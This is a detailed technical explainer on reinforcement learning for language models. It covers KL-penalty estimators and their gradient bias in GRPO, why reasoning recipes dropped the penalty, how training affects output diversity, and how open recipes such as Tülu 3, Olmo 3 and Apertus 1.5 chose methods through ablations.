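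The standard correction is an importance weight, w = π/π_old, which accounts for the difference between the current policy's probability of generating a token and the older policy's. PPO already multiplies each advantage by this ratio, subject to clipping, so a penalty in the reward is corrected automatically. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO keeps the penalty separate and leaves out the weight. They propose multiplying k3 by w.

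This also fixes the original problem with k3. Both w and k3 depend on the current policy, so the product rule gives

∇(w · k3) = w · (k3 + 1 − δ) · ∇log π = w · log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π

which is the correct gradient for each token, weighted for the older sample. The weight helps even when the samples are fresh. It then equals 1, but its gradient isn't zero, and that gradient supplies the missing part. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that this version of k3 has both the right average and the right average gradient at each position.

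For k2, the program has to treat w as a constant, because k2 already has the correct gradient and differentiating w would add an error. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) offers another combination, reporting the value of k3 but using the gradient of k2. It notes that without w, k2 also becomes biased with older samples, though generally less than k1 or k3.

DeepSeek, whose GRPO paper had popularized k3 in the loss, adopted the weighted version in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The report says that the old version gave unbounded weight to tokens that the current policy considered much less likely than the reference policy did, and that the resulting noise could accumulate and make training unstable. Suppose a token has probability 0.5 under the reference policy, 0.01 under the older policy that sampled it, and 0.001 under the current policy. The old k3 gradient multiplies ∇log π by −499. The corrected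 one multiplies it by the importance weight, 0.1, times −ln 500, which is about −0.62. DeepSeek credits the change with more stable convergence but does not report how much difference it made.

Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B scored 52% on AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition, when trained with their method, compared with a best score of 41% under GRPO. But besides correcting the KL penalty, their method changed the clipping and the choice of training problems and periodically updated the reference policy, so the gain is weak evidence that the corrected penalty helps.

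Even the corrected version is incomplete for whole responses. The weight accounts for the choice of each token but not for the text before it, which also came from the older policy. Correcting for that would require multiplying the ratios of all the tokens, and the product can become very large. If each of a thousand tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. Programs therefore omit this correction, which leaves some bias but avoids extreme noise.

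Asynchronous training makes the samples even older because some machines generate responses while others update the policy. None of the four configurations has the correct gradient for whole responses in this setting. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on a number puzzle called Countdown with asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level means older samples. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, even though β was only 0.005, but unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty. They found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at asynchrony level 10, and k1 in the reward again beat k3 in the loss on every evaluation.

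### Moving the penalty back to the reward

*What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that nearly every GRPO implementation still gets the gradient wrong. It advises developers to put k1 in the reward until libraries adopt the weighted version of k3. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward in the popular libraries VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL.

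The advice needs some care with GRPO, which divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards. Suppose all four responses to a problem are correct, so their rewards differ only because of the KL penalty. If the summed k1 estimates are 10, 11, 12 and 13, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whatever β is. A penalty that should have been tiny then has about as much influence as a difference between right and wrong answers. Shah and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments by using RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2* does not divide by it either.

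### Why did the biased gradient train well for so long?

The bias is tiny when the policy is close to the reference policy. When the policy's probability is 0.55 and the reference probability is 0.5, the correct gradient is 0.0497, and using k3 in the loss gives 0.0500. If a model learns to solve math problems without moving far from its starting point, the two gradients never differ much.

The forward KL is also a reasonable penalty. Zhang and colleagues tested both directions with properly derived gradients. On AIME 2024, the best score was 61.8% with the forward KL and 52.6% with the reverse KL, and the two were about equal on AIME 2025. Their reference policy was a recent version of the trained one, so the result may not carry over to a fixed reference, but it gives no reason to think the forward KL is harmful. Shah and colleagues suggest that k3 in the loss trains stably because it minimizes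 a forward KL at each token.

An error in the penalty also does little harm if the penalty matters little. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics, and many developers of reasoning models have removed it. Those who keep it usually choose β by trying several values. If the penalty's gradient is on average twice as strong as it should be, this search will tend to settle on half the β, and the error will go unnoticed.

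Ordinary checks do not reveal the error either. The average of k3 over fresh samples is correct, so a plot of the KL divergence during training looks normal. A developer might also remove the reward and check that the policy returns to the reference. In simulations by Tang and Munos, the policy did return with k3 in the loss, but more slowly than with the correct gradient. A developer can detect the mistake by using a vocabulary of a few tokens, setting the policy far from the reference, and comparing the program's average gradient with the exact one.

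## Why did reasoning training drop the KL penalty?

Many developers of reasoning models dropped the KL penalty because a verifiable reward removes the main reason for it, and because the penalty restrains the policy when long training has to move it far from its starting point. Dropping the penalty also saves memory, since the reference policy no longer has to stay loaded. But few published experiments have tested the removal by itself, and in one that did, training without the penalty collapsed.

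### What the penalty was for

RLHF needed the penalty mostly because its reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. When a program instead checks an answer against the known solution, its accuracy doesn't depend on how closely the text resembles what the reference policy would write. Such a program can still have loopholes, such as weak tests that incorrect code passes.

The penalty also kept the text fluent. A verifiable reward only partly replaces this protection, because it usually depends on the final answer and not on the reasoning before it. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that a policy without the penalty may drift into incoherent or irrelevant output. Incoherent reasoning presumably leads to fewer correct answers, though, so the reward still discourages it to some extent.

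The last reason for the KL penalty was to preserve variety. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argued that maximizing reward alone makes a policy collapse onto a few outputs. Verifiable rewards don't prevent this, since a policy that always writes the same correct solution gets the maximum reward.

Longer responses have also increased the penalty, because KL divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens. At β = 0.04, DeepSeek's original setting for GRPO, that makes the penalty 4, while the reward for a correct answer is typically 1. In principle, a policy could improve with much less divergence. If the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time, the closest policy that always solves it has a KL divergence of only log 100, or 4.6 nats. But real updates also change many tokens that have no bearing on the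 answer, and those changes add to the penalty too.

### Recipes without a penalty

Two recipes from March 2025 helped make the removal standard. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source reinforcement learning system, uses a version of GRPO with no KL term. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* says the term was removed to encourage exploration. DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit, weights all tokens equally, and replaces groups of responses that are all correct or all wrong. The other recipe, Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), corrects a bias in GRPO that can make wrong responses grow longer. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO took 27 hours on eight GPUs and achieved a state-of-the-art result for the time. Both recipes changed several things at once, so their good results are only weak evidence about the penalty.

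Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, followed both recipes in training the Allen Institute for AI's open models. They explain that dropping the penalty allows less restricted updates, and they report that it caused neither over-optimization nor instability. They give no comparison with a penalized run, but the training results are reassuring. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's performance had still not leveled off after 2,300 steps. In the 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised instruction following from 75.9% to 88.2% on one benchmark and general knowledge from 74.8% to 77.8% on another, although a few other scores fell slightly.

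About a fifth of Olmo 3's prompts were general chat, for which another language model scored the responses, so not all of its rewards were verifiable. The KL penalty's original purpose still applied to these prompts. The result therefore suggests that training on a mixture of tasks can work without the penalty even when some of the rewards are learned. It doesn't show that training on a learned reward alone would be safe without the penalty.

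ProRL, another 2025 method, keeps the penalty but updates the reference policy. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL divergence comes to dominate the objective. ProRL therefore periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the trained policy and resets the optimizer.

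By the formula for the optimal policy, if training reached the optimum between resets, each stage would multiply the probabilities by exp(reward/β) again. Ten stages at β = 0.01 would then lead to the same policy as one stage at β = 0.001. So ProRL's penalty limits how far the policy moves in each stage, but with enough resets, the policy can still end up far from where it began.

### What limits drift when beta is zero

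Other parts of training also slow changes to the policy. Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, but not how far it moves over the whole run, because each new batch starts from the current policy. If a token's odds rose by 20% on each of 100 batches, they would end up about 80 million times as high.

Small learning rates have a similar effect. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), for example, used a rate of 10^−6. With updates this small, 16-bit rounding can erase many of the changes to individual weights. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that models trained in a 32-bit format, without this rounding, performed just as well, so the rounding probably isn't an important safeguard.

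"RL's Razor" mainly finds that sampling from the current policy keeps the policy close to its starting point. Its experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions and tool use, either by imitation or with GRPO. The GRPO runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Across dozens of runs with different settings, GRPO could improve the new skill while leaving scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged. Imitation reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older abilities.

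To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce train on samples from the current policy, while imitation and SimPO train on responses from elsewhere. Only GRPO and SimPO also learn from incorrect responses. 1–0 Reinforce behaved like GRPO and SimPO behaved like imitation, so the source of the responses mattered more than whether they included incorrect ones.

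The source of the training data affects how far a policy moves from its starting point. Suppose a policy gives correct answer A with probability 0.3, correct answer B with probability 0.1, and wrong answers otherwise. Discarding the wrong answers leaves A at 0.75 and B at 0.25, with a KL divergence of 0.92 nats from the original policy, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. If the training data contain only B, imitating them gives the same accuracy but a divergence of 2.30 nats.

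Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealized conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the policy closest to the starting one among those that are always right. They also found that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-classification task and 71% in the language-model experiments. They did not test the largest models or study training on samples from older policies, which is common in large systems.

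This gives developers a reason not to worry about removing the penalty in ordinary runs, since the policy may stay fairly close to the reference policy anyway. But such runs also gain little from removing it. The penalty matters more in runs long enough to move the policy far, where removing it has larger benefits and risks.

### When removing the penalty caused a collapse

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for a penalty. It trained small transformers from scratch to produce a string of binary tokens, with a reward only if the whole string was correct. The policy made eight attempts per prompt. The table shows the share of strings with at least one mistake after training.

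| String length | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO without it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | over 95% |

The reward is very sparse. A random guess at an eight-token string is right once in 256 tries, so at first only about 3% of groups contain a success. In every other group, all the samples get the same reward, so their advantages are zero.

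However, Kaddour's penalty measures divergence from the policy that generated the current batch, not from a fixed starting model. This makes it more like clipping than like the penalty in the RLHF formula. The program made four passes over each batch. On the first pass, the policy is still the one that generated the batch, so the penalty's gradient is zero. In a separate test with larger groups and batches, GRPO with a single pass per batch had an error rate of only 4.3%. The penalty therefore seems to matter here because it makes reusing the same data safer.

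Another of Kaddour's tests supports this interpretation. Removing all groups with equal rewards, which give GRPO no reward signal, raised the error from 6.3% to 29.7%. On later passes over a batch, the penalty on those groups had been pulling the policy back toward the copy that generated them. But GRPO's results were erratic in this setup, with an error of 37.6% for two passes per batch, so the exact sizes of these differences mean little. Kaddour also tested language models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, but did not test removing the penalty from them.

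A penalty also makes sense when the reward looks verifiable but isn't. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trains models without known solutions by rewarding agreement with the majority of their own answers. A policy can get full reward by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong. To avoid directly reinforcing that behavior, the method excludes the answer's tokens from the loss, and it keeps a KL penalty on the reasoning. The paper proves that the KL divergence of collapsed reasoning grows with its length, assuming that such reasoning departs from the reference at a constant share of positions. The penalty deters collapse only if β is large enough.

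Many systems with verifiable rewards also kept the penalty. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) included it when training a range of open base models, to limit how far training could move them. In two studies of visual reasoning, *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment"* set β to 0.04 and *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) set it to 0.0001. A divergence of 100 nats gives a penalty of 4 with the first setting and 0.01 with the second, so a recipe can include the penalty and still barely constrain the model.

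### Does the penalty preserve variety?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the usual argument that the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by a positive number, so every response the reference policy could write keeps some probability. This is correct, but that probability can be far too small to matter.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) shows that the optimum itself can easily lose variety. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other at β = 0.001. When the better response starts out less likely, β determines which one dominates, as in the paper's example where the rewards are 0.75 and 1 and the reference policy makes the lower-reward response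 about 6.7 times as likely as the other.

| β | Odds of the second response over the first at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.8 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | about 10 billion |

Only a narrow range of β keeps both responses common, and that range differs from pair to pair.

Verifiable rewards usually give all correct answers the same score, so the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's odds between any two correct answers, whatever β is. If the reference policy makes one correct solution a million times as likely as another, so does the optimal policy.

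GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to answer either "1" or "2", with equal reward for both. Across a range of β, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers in all but one of the ordinary runs. Most runs settled on "1", which the starting model already favored.

The formula for the optimum explains only part of this result. It predicts that the starting odds survive, so it cannot explain why the less likely answer disappears or why some runs settled on "2". The way training proceeds must also contribute. Suppose that, in the earlier example with correct answers A and B, each answer has its own logit and training follows the exact policy gradient with no penalty. Each correct answer's logit then rises in proportion to its current probability, so A's lead over B grows.

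| Policy | A (correct) | B (correct) | Wrong answers | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Closest policy that is always right | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Policy gradient at 99% accuracy | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 24 |

B loses more than half its probability even though it is always correct. This also shows that the convergence theorem in *RL's Razor* is idealized, because ordinary gradient steps need not lead to the closest policy.

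A KL penalty would pull the odds back toward 3, but only weakly. Giving up B altogether adds only 0.29 nats of divergence compared with the closest policy that is always right. At β = 0.001, the added penalty is 0.0003 of a correct answer's reward, which random variation between batches could easily outweigh. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

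Changing the reward is a more direct remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues give good but unlikely responses a bonus equal to β times the log of the ratio between the probability of the most likely good response and their own. This makes all good responses equally likely at the optimum. With this reward, many runs in the experiment with "1" and "2" kept both answers. The benefit was less clear on creative chat prompts. The average number of distinct kinds of response was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO, and 4.14 or 4.62 with the new reward, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so GRPO had not measurably reduced this variety.

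### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss of diversity through 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The Think models reason before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models skip imitation and DPO. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

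| Model line | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety happened before reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the large drop in the Think line to its imitation data, which came from only two teacher models. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning could not have restored that variety, because it would have kept the policy close to a reference model that had already lost it.

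Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, but the correct answers also became more alike. This makes it less useful to sample many answers and take the most common one. On GSM8K, voting among 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24% and the final Think model's by only 0.4%, although Think was already right 93% of the time.

Reinforcement learning without a penalty can still reduce variety. In the Instruct line, it removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, where the reward favors one dominant way of solving the problems. The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety, but their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model, so training may have changed them little. None of the runs used a KL penalty, so the study cannot show whether one would have helped. Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless suggest that training without a penalty can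 partly reverse the narrowing from DPO. The gain in the Think line is consistent with that, but the Instruct line lost even more variety after DPO.

### Choosing whether to keep it

The evidence favors dropping the penalty, or making it very weak, when a reliable program checks the answers, the starting model already solves some of the problems, and the training samples are recent. Long runs benefit most. If a developer still wants a penalty in a long run, resetting the reference model is a reasonable compromise.

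Keeping a KL penalty is safer when the reward comes mainly from a learned model or from the policy's own majority vote. When successes are rare and training makes several updates on each batch, the evidence supports a penalty that keeps the policy close to the one that generated the batch, though making fewer updates may work as well.

It is less clear whether asynchronous training can do without the penalty. The number puzzle experiments described in the previous section were unstable without one, but Olmo 3 trained asynchronously without one. Olmo 3 also limited the effect of mismatches between the probabilities computed by its generation and training software, which may have helped keep training stable.

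The KL penalty can at best preserve the variety of the reference policy, so a developer who mainly wants varied answers is better off starting with more varied imitation data or a reward that favors rare correct answers.

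## How do open training recipes choose methods that theory does not rank?

Developers of open models choose methods mostly by ablation. They train the same model several times, changing one ingredient each time, and keep the version with the best benchmark scores unless it costs too much. An ablation can show that a choice worked for one model and one dataset, but it is weaker evidence about other models. Some of the best-documented results reversed when developers changed the data, the model size or an earlier stage of training.

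### Settings that carried over

In 2023, the largest model trained with DPO was Tülu 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) copied their settings from Zephyr-Beta, a model one-tenth the size. They trained for three passes through UltraFeedback at a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7 and were surprised that training was stable at every size they tried.

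| Model size | AlpacaEval | Multilingual questions (TydiQA) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 73.9 → 85.1 | 46.4 → 44.5 | 54.7 → 56.3 |
| 13 billion | 78.9 → 89.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 61.5 → 61.6 |
| 70 billion | 86.6 → 95.1 | 53.6 → 35.8 | 73.8 → 72.1 |

The largest model's average fell because of the multilingual test. Without that test, it would have risen by about one point. So settings for a small model can work on a much larger one, though they may not be the best settings for it.

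### Six tries against one

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) compared four algorithms on UltraFeedback, starting from an early version of their 8-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

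Only length-normalized DPO improved on the starting model, so the recipe uses it. But it was also run six times, more than any other method, and its average score of 54.1 was lower than the score from the single run of ordinary DPO. The best length-normalized run made one pass through the data, while an otherwise identical run with three passes scored 53.4. The ordinary DPO run also made three passes, so it might have improved on the starting model too if it had stopped earlier.

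Lambert and colleagues compared DPO with PPO again later in development, using the same prompts for both. PPO scored slightly lower, but they had trained its reward model only once and had not tuned it. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. They acknowledge that more tuning might have improved PPO. They chose DPO because experiments with it took less compute and because it is hard to tell in advance which reward model will produce a good policy. They kept PPO for the final stage of training, where the rewards were verifiable.

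Their experiments with the 70-billion-parameter model show how one choice can depend on another. The table gives average scores for two mixtures of preference data.

| Learning rate | Earlier mixture | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^−7 | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| 2 × 10^−7 | 71.2 | 74.4 |

The earlier mixture scores better at the higher learning rate, which Tülu 2 used, but the final mixture scores better by more than three points at the lower rate. A team that kept the higher rate and changed only the data would therefore have stayed with the worse mixture.

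Data mattered at least as much as the algorithm. Replacing UltraFeedback with the best mixture raised the average score by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 for the larger one. Adding distinct prompts helped, but expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by pairing more responses to the same prompts did not. Switching among five judge models changed the average by at most 0.7 points.

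### Learning from weaker models

Tülu 3's preference pairs came from a pool of mostly strong models, and having GPT-4o rate the responses cost about $10,000. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the responses don't have to be good, because a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, the delta, even when neither is better than what the model already writes.

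The student model was Tülu 3 8B before preference training. For each prompt, Llama 3.2 3B wrote the preferred response and the even smaller Llama 3.2 1B wrote the dispreferred one. The 3B model's response always counted as preferred, so no judge compared the two. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K. The two imitation results come from Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*.

| Training | Student's accuracy |
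|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| Imitating the 3B model, which scores 75.7% | 70.3% |
| Imitating the 1B model, which scores 44.4% | 46.4% |
| DPO, preferring the 3B model's responses to the 1B model's | 81.5% |

The 3B model is almost as good as the student on GSM8K, so a pair of smaller models is a harder test of the hypothesis. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores only 66.2%, but training the student to prefer its responses over those of a 0.5B model raised the student's score to 79.8%.

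Geng and colleagues explain that the difference between the two responses in a preference pair gives the model a direction for improvement, and that the model can keep going past the better response. They demonstrated this with Llama 3.2 3B, which normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, far more than the preferred responses had, and almost every word became a heading. The average was 1.1 when the preference was reversed and 6.1 when both responses had three headings, so the direction of the preference caused the change.

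In another test, Llama 3.1 8B was trained with its own responses marked as preferred and the 3B model's as rejected. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with the labels swapped lowered it to 63.2. These changes are small, but the score rose even though the preferred responses were no better than the model's usual output.

The best weak pairs matched Tülu 3's original preference data, averaging 63.4 across all 11 benchmarks compared with 63.0. The preferred responses came from Qwen 2.5 3B, whose average of 57.5 was close to the student's 57.2. But Qwen scored 63.1% on MATH and the student only 31.2%, so these responses were not weak in math. The pairs from Llama 3B and 1B, which raised the student's average to 61.1, are better evidence for the hypothesis.

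Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Scores rose with the quality gap until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse than before. The log-likelihoods of both responses fell in these runs, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was unlearning good behavior. By the same reasoning, likelihood displacement should do less harm with weak pairs, because the preferred responses are no better than what the student already writes.

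The deltas explain changes in safety less well. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, and the student's resistance to jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after it learned to prefer the 3B model's responses. Geng and colleagues suggest that the score fell because the delta favored the less safe model. But Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B, and training the student to prefer its responses still lowered the score to 82.0. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the prompts that all these datasets share may be partly responsible.

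### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the correct one. A student model learns to prefer one teacher's labels over a weaker teacher's. On average, each update moves the student along the better teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's.

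That difference always points partly in the correct direction, however weak both teachers are. The rest comes from the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, the teachers' errors are usually almost at right angles to the student's, so they rarely make the student's errors much worse.

In the paper's example, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student, but the improvement is tiny. If all three models' errors are at right angles to one another, accuracy peaks at about 80.2% and then falls with further training. If the two teachers err in the same direction, most of their errors cancel, and the student can reach about 87.4%. This could be one reason to pair models from the same family, which probably share many errors.

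The theorem also uses a simplified loss that has no reference policy and whose gradient never shrinks as the margin grows. The theorem shows that a model can learn from two weaker teachers, but it doesn't explain the size of the gains in language models.

### What DPO's derivation predicts here

DPO's derivation allows a student model to surpass the preferred responses it trains on. Imitation moves the policy toward the responses in the data, so their quality limits how much it can help. DPO's optimum instead shifts the reference policy toward higher rewards, so the preferred response only needs a higher reward than the rejected response. If pairs of weak responses were enough to determine the true reward of every response, the optimal policy would be at least as good as the student was before training, however bad those pairs were.

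Pairs of weak responses leave out the student's best responses, and the DPO loss doesn't determine what happens to responses outside the data. Delta learning works when the network generalizes from the difference between two mediocre responses to the difference between a mediocre response and a good one. The derivation does not predict this, or that the benefit will level off at a certain quality gap. The harm from pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with its closest rivals also depends on how the network generalizes.

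### Preference training before reinforcement learning

Olmo 3, released in November 2025, used delta learning in a full training recipe. Geng and Lambert say the team fixed its DPO stage by including responses from weak models, choosing the worst response as the dispreferred one, and adding pairs with one response from a larger model and one from a smaller model. The team trained both its reasoning models and those that answer directly with imitation first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

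Ettinger and colleagues report that the reasoning models improved at every stage. They argue that preference training extended the models' reasoning beyond what they could learn by imitation and prepared them for reinforcement learning. The team designed the preference data for the models that answer directly to encourage short answers, and reinforcement learning then improved performance while keeping them short.

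Some of the evidence for this order comes from Tülu 3. Lambert and colleagues started reinforcement learning on GSM8K both from a DPO model and from a model trained only by imitation. Both reached the same reward on the training problems, but the imitation-only model moved further from its starting point. Starting from the stronger model usually gave better test scores. In the 405-billion-parameter version, DPO lowered the MATH score from 63.4% to 59.9%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then raised it to 67.3%, more than recovering the loss.

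This doesn't show that preference training has to come first. Apertus 1.5, discussed below, uses the opposite order, also with reported gains from both stages. Comparing the orders properly would require training the same model both ways with similar tuning.

Ablating each stage separately and keeping the best model can also lead to a worse final model. Geng and Lambert describe two versions of the imitation stage. The first scored lower than the second before DPO but was much better after it.

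### Sweeps at two sizes

Apertus 1.5, released in 2026 by Swiss institutions led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing center, has one of the most detailed published records of preference tuning. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) first tested 60 combinations of learning rate, β and batch size for ordinary DPO on the earlier Apertus 1.0 8B. The ten best average scores were within 0.5 points of one another, and the best was 4.1 points above the starting model. All three batch sizes appeared in the top ten, so batch size seems to matter little.

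The best of the 16 combinations tried for length-normalized DPO gained 5.5 points. Ordinary DPO had many more tries, so this is better evidence for length normalization than Tülu 3's comparison. The best β for length-normalized DPO was 25. For a 500-token response, that is equivalent to 0.05 without normalization, which was also the best value for ordinary DPO. The choice still depends on what the developer wants, because the best ordinary run scored higher on AlpacaEval (37.7 to 30.2), while the best length-normalized run scored higher on ToxiGen, a safety test (73.2 to 64.4).

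The Apertus team compared ways of combining offline and online DPO on an intermediate version of Apertus 1.5 8B. They used development benchmarks to guide their decisions and held-out benchmarks to check them.

| Training | Development average | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 |
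| Offline and online pairs in every batch | 55.5 | 53.8 |

The ranking is the same on the held-out benchmarks, so it doesn't seem to come from overfitting to the development tests. But on four later versions of the model, online DPO alone did as well as the mixture, so the team used only online DPO, which was simpler.

Tülu 2's settings carried over from a small model to a large one, but Apertus's did not. When the team applied the best online settings for the 8-billion-parameter model to Apertus 1.0 70B, the average response shrank from 280 tokens to 160, and the coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3. The overall average score still rose from 46.3 to 47.6, so a team looking only at that average could have missed these changes. With a lower learning rate and a larger β, the overall average reached 49.1 and the coding score hardly changed.

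The 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 had started giving answers that were too short during reinforcement learning. Offline DPO raised their average length from 253 tokens to 501, so the team ran it before online DPO. Preference training raised the final models' average scores from 49.3 to 54.8 at 8 billion parameters and from 55.3 to 61.2 at 70 billion.

Two errors show that an ablation tests the code as well as the method it is meant to implement. In the runs used to choose the learning rate for online DPO, the responses came from the initial policy instead of the current one. The team fixed the error but kept the learning rate. The team also left a later stage, which trains the model to follow a written charter, out of the 70-billion-parameter recipe because it seemed to hurt math performance. After the release, they traced the problem to mismatched tokenizer settings between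 that stage and DPO. With matching settings, training was stable and the model followed the charter slightly better.

### Specialists merged into one model

Several leading open recipes changed in 2026. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a pattern called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Developers first train separate specialists, for example in math, code and web search, usually by imitation followed by reinforcement learning. A general model, the student, then writes its own responses. For each response, the specialist in that subject supplies its token probabilities, and training reduces the KL divergence from the student to the specialist.

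This is the same divergence as in the RLHF penalty, with a specialist replacing the reference policy. In RLHF the divergence only restrains the policy, but here it provides the learning signal, so an error in its gradient could do much more harm. In Tang and Munos's imitation experiment, described earlier, a common version of that error left the student far from its teacher.

Xiaomi's MiMo Flash v2 introduced the pattern in January 2026 with about six specialists. DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra later used more than ten. Lambert and Timbers give two main reasons for the change. Reinforcement learning on many subjects at once eventually improves some and worsens others, and separate teams can train specialists in parallel. Techniques for on-policy distillation had also improved.

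In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert quotes NVIDIA's finding that straightforward merging was not effective for specialists with very different training. NVIDIA suspects that the student's responses were too unfamiliar for those specialists to judge reliably. Microsoft used a different method for MAI-Thinking-1, training the model to imitate the responses of three specialists and then running another round of reinforcement learning.

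Timbers says DPO has mostly disappeared from the leading recipes, which now usually use preferences as a reward during reinforcement learning. Lambert suspects that DPO helped models like Olmo 3 because they had been trained to imitate other models' outputs, which left small flaws for DPO to correct. Recipes that take more of their imitation data from their own models would gain less from it. Lambert still expects DPO to be useful to teams building a new recipe with limited computing power. The Apertus results fit that view, but Apertus ran DPO after reinforcement learning, so correcting flaws left by imitation cannot be its only use.

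Lambert and Timbers discuss no published comparison showing that the leading recipes do better without preference optimization. Timbers notes that Nemotron 3 Super, an earlier NVIDIA model, gained a lot from an RLHF stage, and suspects that some recipe changes follow fashion more than rigorous ablations. Even detailed reports can disagree. Timbers recalls that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 both changed the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are, during reinforcement learning. One report recommended starting high and going lower, and the other the reverse.
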